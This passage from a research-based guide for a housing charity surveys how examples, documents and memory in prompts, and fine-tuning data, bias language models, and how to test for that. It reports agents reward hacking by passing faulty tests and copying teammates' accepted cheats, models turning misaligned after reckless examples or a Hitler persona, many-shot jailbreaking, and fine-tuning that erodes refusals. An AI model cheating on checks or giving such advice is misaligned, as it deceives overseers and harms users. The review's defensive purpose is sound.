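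Small transformers trained from scratch on mathematical tasks give less consistent results. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), models that sorted inputs into two classes still did well on new cases when 40% of the example labels were reversed. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), adding random amounts to 10 of 39 example answers made models' numerical predictions significantly worse. The difference may be partly because a majority of correct labels can still lead to the right class, whereas an error in a number shifts the estimate directly.

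Wrong answers earlier in a conversation can also mislead fairly recent models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt spatial reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without two earlier wrong answers in view. It measured whether the problems a model solved reliably on its own were also the ones it solved after seeing the errors. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so being reliable on a problem gave GPT-4.1 little protection.

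Telling a model that some of its examples are wrong doesn't seem to help. Yan and colleagues tried this, and in another version gave the exact number of wrong examples, but neither warning made a significant difference for most models. These warnings don't identify the bad examples, so the charity would do better to find and correct them.

### Features that go with a label

Examples can consistently skew a model's answers even when all their labels are correct. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this with tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They gave 16 correctly labelled examples to five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, choosing the longest available texts for one label and the shortest for the other. The models then did worse on new texts whose length didn't match the examples for their label. At the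 charity, if the eviction examples were the long ones, a tenant's long message about a broken boiler might be filed under evictions.

The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and typically grew stronger up to 32, the most that Schoch and Ji tried. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the two labels was enough to cause it. Model size had no consistent effect. These results fit the Bayesian prediction that a consistent pattern gains weight with every example, though 32 examples are far fewer than 1,000 and the study tested no large models.

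Fine-tuning on 200 examples with the same skew also taught models to rely on length. Schoch and Ji found that giving a fine-tuned model 16 examples with the opposite pattern could counteract this. The charity could similarly include long repair requests and short eviction notices. But balancing works only for features that somebody has thought of, and a set of 1,000 requests has many features.

Xu and colleagues tested a more serious feature, the patient's skin tone. They kept the number of examples constant but made malignant lesions more common in the examples from one skin-tone group than in those from the other. The rate at which the models predicted malignancy then differed between the groups by up to 30 percentage points. The same kind of skew between men and women in chest X-rays produced differences of only about 10 points. The researchers suspect this is because the models recognised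 skin tone easily but were much worse at telling sex from an X-ray. Language models can also easily recognise a foreign name, so examples skewed by name may have a similar effect.

Even balanced examples skewed GPT-4o's predictions. Without examples, it predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. After it saw examples with the same rate of malignancy in both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Xu and colleagues did not find the cause, though stereotypes from training are one possibility. They advise measuring results separately for each group, whatever examples are used.

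The subject matter of the examples can also shift the answers. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-J four sets of example news articles with the same labels in the same order. In one set, even the articles labelled "sports" or "world" related to business. The test articles were divided equally among four categories, so each category should have received an average probability of 25%. "Business" received 34% with the business-related set, and "sports" received 30% with a sports-related set.

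Calibrating with "N/A" can miss this, so Jang and colleagues estimate the tilt from the examples themselves. They take each example in turn, remove its label, and have the model predict it from the remaining examples. They do this once with the original text, giving the probabilities Pᵢ, and once with the words in random order, giving Rᵢ. For K examples, the final answer is the label with the highest value of

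p(label | new text, examples) / [(1/K) × the sum over i of (½Pᵢ + ½Rᵢ)]

Over 27 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. The researchers used eight examples, which required 16 extra predictions. The charity's 1,000 examples would require 2,000 extra runs of a long prompt, costing up to $600 at GPT-6.1 Sol's price without caching. The method would also leave the former employee's habit in place, because dividing by an average corrects a bias that affects every request, and this one affects only clients with foreign names.

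### Written rules and a test with changed names

To counter a skew that depends on the client, the charity could put a sentence above its examples saying that a client's name never affects urgency. This is more specific than the warnings that failed in Yan and colleagues' tests, because it tells the model what to ignore. But hundreds of past decisions in the prompt would contradict the rule, and the tests on CL-bench showed that models often misapply rules even without such a conflict.

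Another option is to replace most of the examples with written rules. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, a model condenses a large set of examples into a short text that replaces them in the prompt. On mathematics and science questions, the cheat sheet did better than the hundreds of examples, but no better than a handful of them. The main advantage for the charity is that staff can read a page or two of rules and cross out a bad one. However, a model that summarises biased decisions may describe them as if they followed the official policy, and the summary may lose the fine distinctions that made the examples useful.

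The charity can check for this kind of skew without knowing the right category for each request. A caseworker takes 200 requests, copies each one with only the name changed from a British one to a foreign one, and compares the categories the model gives the two versions. Suppose 14 pairs differ, and in 12 of them the request with the foreign name gets the less urgent category. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen by chance about once in 77 tests.

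If the test finds a skew, the charity can remove names from both the examples and the new requests, but the way a client writes may still reveal where they come from. A more thorough remedy is to have two caseworkers re-sort the affected examples without seeing the names or the old categories. The corrected labels would work equally well in a prompt or as training data.

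## Stereotypes and false statements in long contexts

If the charity's manual gives a new savings limit for the Winter Fund, the model should use it, even if it learned a different figure from an old web page in training. If a case note contains a remark that people from a certain country exaggerate their problems, the model should disregard it. Both are text in the same prompt, and nothing marks one as policy and the other as prejudice. Always trusting the prompt would lead the model to accept the remark, while always trusting its training would lead it to use the old savings limit.

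The prompt is the only authority on the charity's own rules. On public facts, such as whether a law is still in force, either the prompt or the model's training data may be out of date. A remark about a group of people may not contradict anything in the training data, but it shouldn't affect the decision even if it is true on average.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models false documents on subjects they knew. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, none of them among the current leaders. The researchers started with 150 exam questions in health, economics and psychology and kept the 86 that suited the experiment and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. Another model then wrote a plausible document supporting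 one of the wrong answers to each question.

With the document in the prompt, the models chose the false answer in most cases, and only about a third of their answers mentioned any conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged those least often. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the right answer more often than the others. Gemini and the two open models fairly often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in their answers, so a caseworker who sees only the answer would get no warning.

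The researchers also set more realistic tasks, such as drafting a public leaflet from the document. The models nearly always flagged wildly implausible false claims, but flagged highly plausible ones only about a quarter of the time. A rule that the government repealed two years ago is about as plausible as a false statement can be, since it was once true. However, the models themselves rated how plausible the claims were, and the researchers used no system prompt (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation), so a simple request to point out contradictions might have helped.

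GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. The stakes made surprisingly little difference, as only those two models were less willing to go along with a false document when the result was for the public rather than for private notes. In more formal documents, all the models were less clear about which claims came from the document and which from their own knowledge. This is a drawback for an office whose main document is a policy manual.

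The charity can find some of these conflicts in advance by borrowing a step from *FutureBench* (2026), which first asks each question without any document. Staff could ask the model fifty questions about housing law without the manual, ask them again with the manual in the prompt, and check every answer that changes. In some cases the manual will have corrected the model, but other changes may lead staff to the repealed rule. The comparison won't reveal errors that the manual and the model share.

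### Training a model to rely on its documents

Whether a model follows a misleading document depends partly on its training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short documents. In one version all eight were relevant and supported the right answer, in another only four did, and in a third all eight came from an unrelated subject. They then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, with no documents, and with documents that pointed to a wrong answer.

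The table gives average percent accuracy over the four subjects. The first figure in each cell is for training with no relevant documents and the second is for training with eight.

| Model | Tested with supporting documents | Tested with none | Tested with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.7 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.5 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
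| Qwen3 4B | 81.2 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.1 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.3 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents made every model better at using good documents but much easier to mislead with bad ones. Four relevant documents were enough to produce most of this effect. Accuracy without documents fell less, and for the 8B model the drop could be due to chance. In law, the subject closest to the charity's work, the 14B model's accuracy with conflicting documents fell from 24% to 4%.

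Before any fine-tuning, the 14B model scored 36.9% with conflicting documents. Fine-tuning it on questions and answers without documents raised that score to 43.4%, and all five model sizes improved, by 2 to 12 points. So fine-tuning can also make a model harder to mislead, depending on what the training data includes alongside the questions.

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that the model takes the easier way to reduce its errors. If the answer is in the text beside the question, copying it is simpler than learning the subject. They support this with a short proof. Let I(k, ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the model to keep its error at or below ρ when it can read k tokens of context. Then

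I(m, ρ) ≤ I(k, ρ) whenever m > k

because a model that reads the longer text can always ignore the extra part and do what the other model did. The proof shows that the weights can hold less when there is more to read. It doesn't show that training will make them hold less.

The researchers looked inside the models. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to store much of the model's knowledge. When training included relevant documents, the pressure to change shifted towards attention in all 20 combinations of model size and subject, and the shift was statistically significant in 19. The researchers then trained only one part at a time. Training attention alone made the 4B model 12 points less accurate with conflicting documents than training the feed-forward part alone, and 2 points more accurate with supporting ones.

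The researchers saw a related effect in small models they trained from scratch on books. Performance on general language tests improved as the training window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined as it grew further. The largest model had only 750 million weights, so this result is weak evidence about how today's million-token models turned out.

The fine-tuning result also applies more narrowly than the paper's title suggests. Each "document" was a single sentence, and the eight together came to about 200 tokens. The training documents were written to support the right answer, so the models probably learned to treat documents as reliable. Nobody tested whether adding some misleading documents would prevent this, though training on a mix of good and poor examples helped with the similar problem of models copying from their prompts. Because the damage comes from training, a charity that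 only writes prompts avoids it. A charity that fine-tunes a model with pages of its manual beside each question could make the model more likely to follow an outdated page.

### Biased remarks that build up in a model's memory

A caseworker may also tell the model things in passing. Many assistants now have long-term memory, software that stores past conversations and adds relevant parts to later prompts. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of those conversations contain stereotypes.

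In one experiment, a simulated user asked 100 exam questions in a row. A small model, GPT-5-nano, rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced aside, leaving the question itself intact. The user might complain about an older colleague who couldn't learn a new tool, express patronising concern for some group, or treat a stereotype as an established statistic. The memory system stored each question and answer.

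After every 20 questions, the researchers paused and gave the model decisions to make from a set of 3,776 scenarios, without storing these in memory. In a typical scenario, the model put a number from 0 to 100 on a worker's likely salary or reliability. Only the worker's group changed between versions. For K groups with average scores s₁ to s_K and an overall mean of s̄, the measure of bias was

spread = √[((s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s_K − s̄)²) / K]

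Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 56 to Asian workers, 51 to White, 42 to Hispanic and 39 to Black workers in the race scenarios, a standard deviation of about 7 points. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in pay, since the task was to predict a salary. The change in the variation as the conversation history grew is more informative.

Ma and colleagues tested six models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly steady even when 30% of the questions contained bias, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B became more biased. The small Llama 3.2 3B resisted the bias better than these two, and the researchers suggest this was because it was worse at learning from its context. That fits the evidence that larger models also learned reversed labels more readily.

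In a second experiment, the asides concerned only one kind of group at a time. After 80 questions, the spread had grown in 70% of the comparisons that involved a different kind of group. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable often went with lower scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age were an exception and tended to reduce other biases, perhaps because they made the model concentrate on speed and efficiency. The 70% includes increases of any size, and random fluctuation alone would produce about 50%. Bias does seem to carry over somewhat between topics, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm this would do.

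Ma and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a system prompt with instructions to ignore stereotypes and judge on merit. With LangMem, it reduced the growth in bias by only 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude 3 Haiku, partly because the model sometimes overcompensated and favoured the disadvantaged group, which also widens the spread. The second remedy used a separate model, with no memory of its own, to inspect each stored piece of memory and attach a warning that named the bias. The next table shows how many points the average spread grew over 80 questions.

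| Model and memory system | No remedy | Warnings by Llama 3.2 3B | Warnings by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Warnings from the stronger model cut the growth roughly in half, while those from the small model did little. The choice of memory system mattered about as much as the remedy. A charity can more simply sort its mail in a fresh session with memory switched off, so that nothing a caseworker said in an earlier session reaches the prompt.

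### Loaded wording in case records

Prejudice in real records is often subtler than a remark about a group. For example, a doctor may write that a patient "is insisting" that his pain is severe, rather than that he still has severe pain. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional medical notes for four conditions and replaced neutral phrases with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, leaving the test results and other clinical facts unchanged. They then had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose between more and less intensive treatment.

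All nine models recommended less intensive treatment when the notes contained such phrases. One sentence had a significant effect, and more sentences increased it, which fits the Bayesian account of skewed examples. Phrases expressing doubt affected treatment decisions the most. The models were most affected on fibromyalgia, a pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm, so there was less evidence to offset the doctor's wording. The most intensive treatment isn't always the best one, but no clinical fact in the notes justified the change.

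Changing the patient's name, age, gender or race had far smaller effects than changing the wording. The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Asking for longer reasoning reduced the bias but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because the model failed to recognise many of the loaded phrases.

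At the charity, "claims the boiler has been off for a week" and "the boiler has been off for a week" describe the same problem. If staff write "claims" more often about some clients than others, the model could treat those clients' cases as less urgent, even without using any information about who they are.

Models can also be biased with no records in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite job applicants to a phone interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the White names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either favoured the Black names, by up to 3 points (Llama 3.1 8B), or showed no significant gap, as with GPT-5.4 mini.

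These results may not carry over to other tasks. Claude 3 Haiku treated the two sets of names about equally in Gao and colleagues' test, but in the salary scenarios it gave Black workers an average score of 34 and White workers 51 before any biased remarks. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that even the direction of a gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in the job description. The charity therefore has to test its model for fairness on its own requests, with its own examples in the prompt, because it can't look up the answer.

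### Changing the client's group

The test with changed names also works for any other characteristic that staff can change without altering the facts of the case, but this condition rules out more than one might expect.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real notes that social workers in London had written about older people and changed the person's gender in each. He started with 2,030 notes of at least 200 words and ended up with 617 usable pairs. He left out duplicates, very long notes, and notes that would describe a different situation if the person's gender changed, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. A program then checked that both versions of a note had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words such as "man" and "woman".

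Meta's Llama 3 summarised the two versions without any measurable difference. Google's Gemma put more emphasis on men's health problems and played down women's needs more often. These are small models from 2024, but the comparison shows why the charity should read replies and summaries as well as categories. Two clients could be put in the same category and still get letters that treat their problems very differently. The exclusions also matter, because domestic violence is a common reason for needing a new home. A housing charity that left out those requests would miss some of the cases where gender matters most.

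### Removing one batch of documents

If a test with changed names shows a gap, staff can try to trace its source by removing one suspect batch from the prompt, running the same pairs again, and checking whether the gap closes. Suppose the former employee filed 150 of the 1,000 examples. The invented figures below continue the earlier case, in which 14 of 200 pairs got different categories.

| Examples in the prompt | Foreign name less urgent | Foreign name more urgent | Net gap | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
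|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 12 | 2 | 5.0 points | 1.3% |
| Without the former employee's 150 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 points | 100% |
| Without 150 others, same mix of categories | 11 | 2 | 4.5 points | 2.2% |
| None | 2 | 3 | −0.5 points | 100% |

The net gap is the difference between the two counts, divided by 200. In this case, removing the employee's examples nearly eliminates the gap, while removing 150 others hardly changes it. With no examples, the model shows no sign of the same bias. Together, these results suggest that the bias comes from the employee's files.

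One random batch is a weak comparison because it might be unusual, so the charity could try 20. If names and files were unrelated, the employee's batch would produce the biggest reduction of all 21 only about one time in 21. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price for cached text, each run of 400 requests costs about $5.50, so 20 extra runs cost about $110 if staff send each run's requests in quick succession. With a fine-tuned model, every row except the last would need its own training run.

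### What the checks can miss

Finding no bias in 200 pairs doesn't rule out a small one. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. At the same rates, 200 pairs would produce about 12 differences, split 8 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 40% of the time even without bias. Running some requests twice unchanged shows how many differences to expect from the model's inconsistency alone.

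A test that changes only the name can't detect bias caused by other words. If staff have written "claims" in every phone note about certain clients, both copies contain the word and the model treats them equally badly. The nine models in Huang and colleagues' experiment would have looked fairly even-handed in a name test. A caseworker could check for this kind of bias by making more pairs that differ only in the loaded phrases.

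The removal check can miss a habit that two employees shared. If both filed requests in the same way, removing one's files may change little because the other's still contain enough similar examples to influence the model. Staff would have to remove both sets of files together. Counting changed categories also misses shifts too small to change the model's first choice. The bits-saved measure for comparing prompts with fine-tuning could detect these shifts if the provider reveals probabilities.

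A large change also doesn't prove that a batch is bad. Removing the new savings limit from the prompt would make many answers worse. The check identifies the text responsible for an answer, but a person still has to decide whether that text states a policy or expresses a prejudice.

Someone also has to suspect a batch before removing it. Software could help by screening the records, but it tends either to miss biased texts or to flag harmless ones. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on texts from 12 collections of stereotypes, hate speech and harmless remarks. Without examples in its prompt, Llama Guard 3, a model that developers use to block harmful content, missed 44% of the biased texts and was especially poor at detecting stereotypes. Llama 3.1 70B, given ten examples, missed only 5% but flagged 56% of the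 harmless texts.

A much smaller model, fine-tuned on more than 20,000 texts, also missed 5% and flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Fine-tuning clearly did better here, but a prompt with ten examples doesn't show what a long prompt could do. If 20 of the charity's 1,000 requests contained prejudice, the small model would flag about 19 of them at those rates, along with some 220 harmless ones. A caseworker could read 240 requests in a morning. But the test texts were mostly short sentences and social media posts, and the model would probably miss a note whose only sign of prejudice is the word "claims".

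Staff who review the model's decisions one at a time may not notice the bias either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI whose recommendations favoured some races over others. Even when the bias was only moderate, people followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. The charity would learn more if a caseworker sorted a sample of requests before seeing the model's answers.

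## Harmful examples in prompts and in training data

The faults described so far damage the task they occur in. For example, skewed examples of housing requests lead a model to sort housing requests badly. Harmful examples can also affect how a model responds on other subjects. Suppose a former volunteer at the charity answered tenants' letters with reckless advice, such as gambling the rent money to clear their arrears, and the charity uses those replies to show a model how to respond. The model might then also give reckless advice about loneliness or medicines. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is exposed to bad examples from one narrow area. A misaligned answer goes against human values or the developer's intentions.

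### Fine-tuning on bad answers from one field

Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and personal finance. Subtly wrong advice caused about as much misalignment as obviously wrong advice, and both caused more than the insecure code. This matters to a charity whose letters are mostly advice, because a busy caseworker could easily miss a subtle error.

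It is hard to say how often such a model misbehaves. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that reported rates depend on the small set of questions most studies use, the choice of judge, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

Stopping fine-tuning early seems to avoid some of the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, checked models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, when the model had almost finished learning its task. Stopping early prevented it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. With medical data, it avoided a related problem, a spread of untruthful answers, in only 67% of cases.

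### The same effect from a prompt

Afonin and colleagues later showed that bad examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, without any change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that earlier prompts of this kind both showed the model harmful answers and ended with an empty space for the next answer, which cued the model to continue in the same way.

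To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports. They presented each set either as an assistant's replies to users or, with the same wording, as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked the model 64 questions, 35 of which had no connection with money, danger, health or crime. Another model judged Gemini's answers, and people checked a sample without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

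| Subject of the eight answers | Questions | As replies to continue | As documents to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Money | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question came from a user who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family back home when the reckless answers were presented as replies, but suggested learning a few phrases of the local language when they were presented as documents.

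Other models were less susceptible. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after the replies about money and never after the documents. In a smaller test with 32 answers per condition, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either case. Smaller open models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. All of these models are older than the current leading models, which may or may not be more resistant.

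Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the influence of harmful demonstrations grows predictably with their number, up to hundreds. But when Liu and colleagues gave Gemini examples of reckless financial replies, the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions was about 40% with two to eight examples and 8% with 64, because the model refused more often as the prompt grew. They used only one set of examples, all reckless, and did not test the mixture the charity is more likely to have, which is a few reckless letters among hundreds of sensible ones.

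### Laying out domain data

Liu and colleagues then presented one set of eight financial answers to Gemini in several other ways.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and replies, with a space for the next reply | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and replies, with a label calling them bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and replies, with a label calling them case reports | 0.8% |
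| Log of an assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that style | 68.0% |

The effect therefore needs both harmful content and a cue to continue it. The question-and-answer format is harmless by itself, and labelling the content a document doesn't prevent the effect if the prompt also asks the model to imitate it. When the financial documents were harmless, the same request produced no misaligned answers.

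This suggests that the charity should arrange its material by how the model is meant to use it. The model should consult the manual, so the manual belongs under a heading that says so, separate from any examples. The 1,000 sorted requests set a pattern for the model to continue, and presenting them as background documents would probably make them less useful. They also carry less risk of this kind, because the model only has to output a category name.

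Old letters to clients are the most dangerous material. A prompt that puts the instruction to write "in the style of our previous letters" above an archive nobody has read resembles the last row of the table. Ten letters a caseworker has checked would be a safer guide to style than 500 unread ones.

A system prompt can add some protection. When Liu and colleagues wrote user messages asking Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, between 40% and 56% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt telling the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each version of the test were misaligned. They caution that this doesn't show the method would stop a determined attacker.

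Careful layout also does little to stop a model from repeating false information. If the charity presents its manual as reference material, a repealed rule in it is unlikely to make the model reckless about other subjects. But clients who ask about that rule may still get the wrong answer, as Luo and colleagues' tests with false documents suggest.

### Cheating among AI agents

Prompts increasingly contain text that other models wrote. AI agents, which are models that use tools for multi-step tasks, often work in teams and read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad behaviour passes between agents this way. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded.

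Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Under the instructions, agents had to avoid getting round the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program produce the answer the test required. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

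Marking a cheat as unacceptable did not stop many agents from copying it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, and only 20% of agents cheated. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

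In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, labelling the answers as bad examples removed the effect completely. The results may differ because the teammate's code showed a way to pass a faulty test that honest programs always failed, whereas reckless financial advice didn't help Gemini with anything. A shortcut in the charity's files could be useful in the same way, for example if a caseworker once closed difficult cases by recording that the client had not replied. The charity should remove such cases from the prompt rather than label them as wrong, although Vaid did not test whether removal stops the copying.

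### Harm from harmless data

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Before release, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a crime, and fine-tuning can partly undo this.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two popular collections of ordinary questions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests after each pass through the data. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often than the originals. The increase was much smaller when Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content, rather than the training process, was responsible.

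Specialising a model doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the general models they came from, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. A careful developer can apparently avoid the problem, but the charity doesn't have one.

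Good examples can also teach a model habits that are wrong in other contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on separate sets of 1,000 acceptable answers. One set concerned breeding farm animals, where choosing by sex is normal. The models gave misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women at most 3.4% of the time before training, and 29% to 51% of the time afterwards. After training on another set, which encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, the models gave bad advice about the privacy of app users 12% to 31% of the time.

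The charity's data could mislead a model in similar ways. Some supported housing accepts only women or only people over 55, and a model fine-tuned on correct referrals to that housing could start using sex or age where neither should matter. Bakman and colleagues didn't test whether putting the same examples in a prompt would have the same effect.

However, harmless text in a prompt can also have surprising effects. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border." After about ten of these, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from 92 to 53 out of 100. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, scoring 70 to 80 even with 32 facts.

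Prompting with some other data, including up to 90 old-fashioned bird names, did not produce such a shift. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 of these names had made it answer like someone from the 19th century (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). Berczi and colleagues think a prompt can bring out a persona only if the model already knows it well from training. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because fine-tuning used more than twice as many examples.

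### Five differences between the routes

| | Bad examples in a prompt | Bad examples in training data |
|---|---|---|
| How long the effect lasts | While the text is in the conversation | As long as anyone uses the new weights |
| Who can read the data | Anyone with access to the prompt | Anyone with the training file, but nobody can read it in the weights |
| How to remove it | Delete the text and start a new conversation | Go back to the original weights, or try to repair the new ones |
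| Who checks it | Usually only the person who wrote the prompt | The provider or whoever trained the model |
| How many users it reaches | Everyone whose conversation includes the text | Everyone who uses the model, whatever the task |

Removing the bad example may not be enough if the conversation continues. Of Vaid's agents that saw an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record was also empty. It was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect had gone. This is another reason for the charity to work in fresh sessions with memory switched off, especially after it corrects a prompt.

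**Removal from the weights.** Going back to the original weights throws away everything useful that the model learned, and other remedies are less certain. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt to counteract them. They suggest that training and prompting add up on a single scale:

log-odds of the persona = starting value + change from fine-tuning + change from the prompt

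The ordinary answers make the last term negative, while each pass through the training data increases the middle term. The prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes, but only 14% after five.

Further training has had mixed results. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a case where additional training on harmless data lowered the misalignment score of an image-reading model's answer from 95 to 55. Bakman and colleagues found that 50 good examples about privacy reliably fixed the privacy problem, while thousands of general safety examples did not. In most of their tests, a few good examples in the prompt also nearly eliminated the misaligned answers. Choosing the right examples for either remedy requires knowing which subject the model handles badly.

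It is also possible to edit the weights directly. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compare the original model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction r associated with refusing. They then change certain weights so that a layer's output h becomes

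h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh

Here α sets the strength of the repair, and Π keeps only the part of h that is most active on harmful requests. For an ordinary request β should be close to zero, so the model's answer hardly changes. In medical, legal and financial versions of two open models, the repair restored much of the refusal behaviour with almost no increase in wrongly refused requests. The method needs direct access to the weights, which customers of a provider's fine-tuning service don't have.

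When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in 2024, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. This was an advantage of the service, which OpenAI is now closing, because a charity that trains an open model has to arrange its own tests. Providers also test their general models before release, but they can't test how those models will behave with one customer's 375 pages in the prompt.

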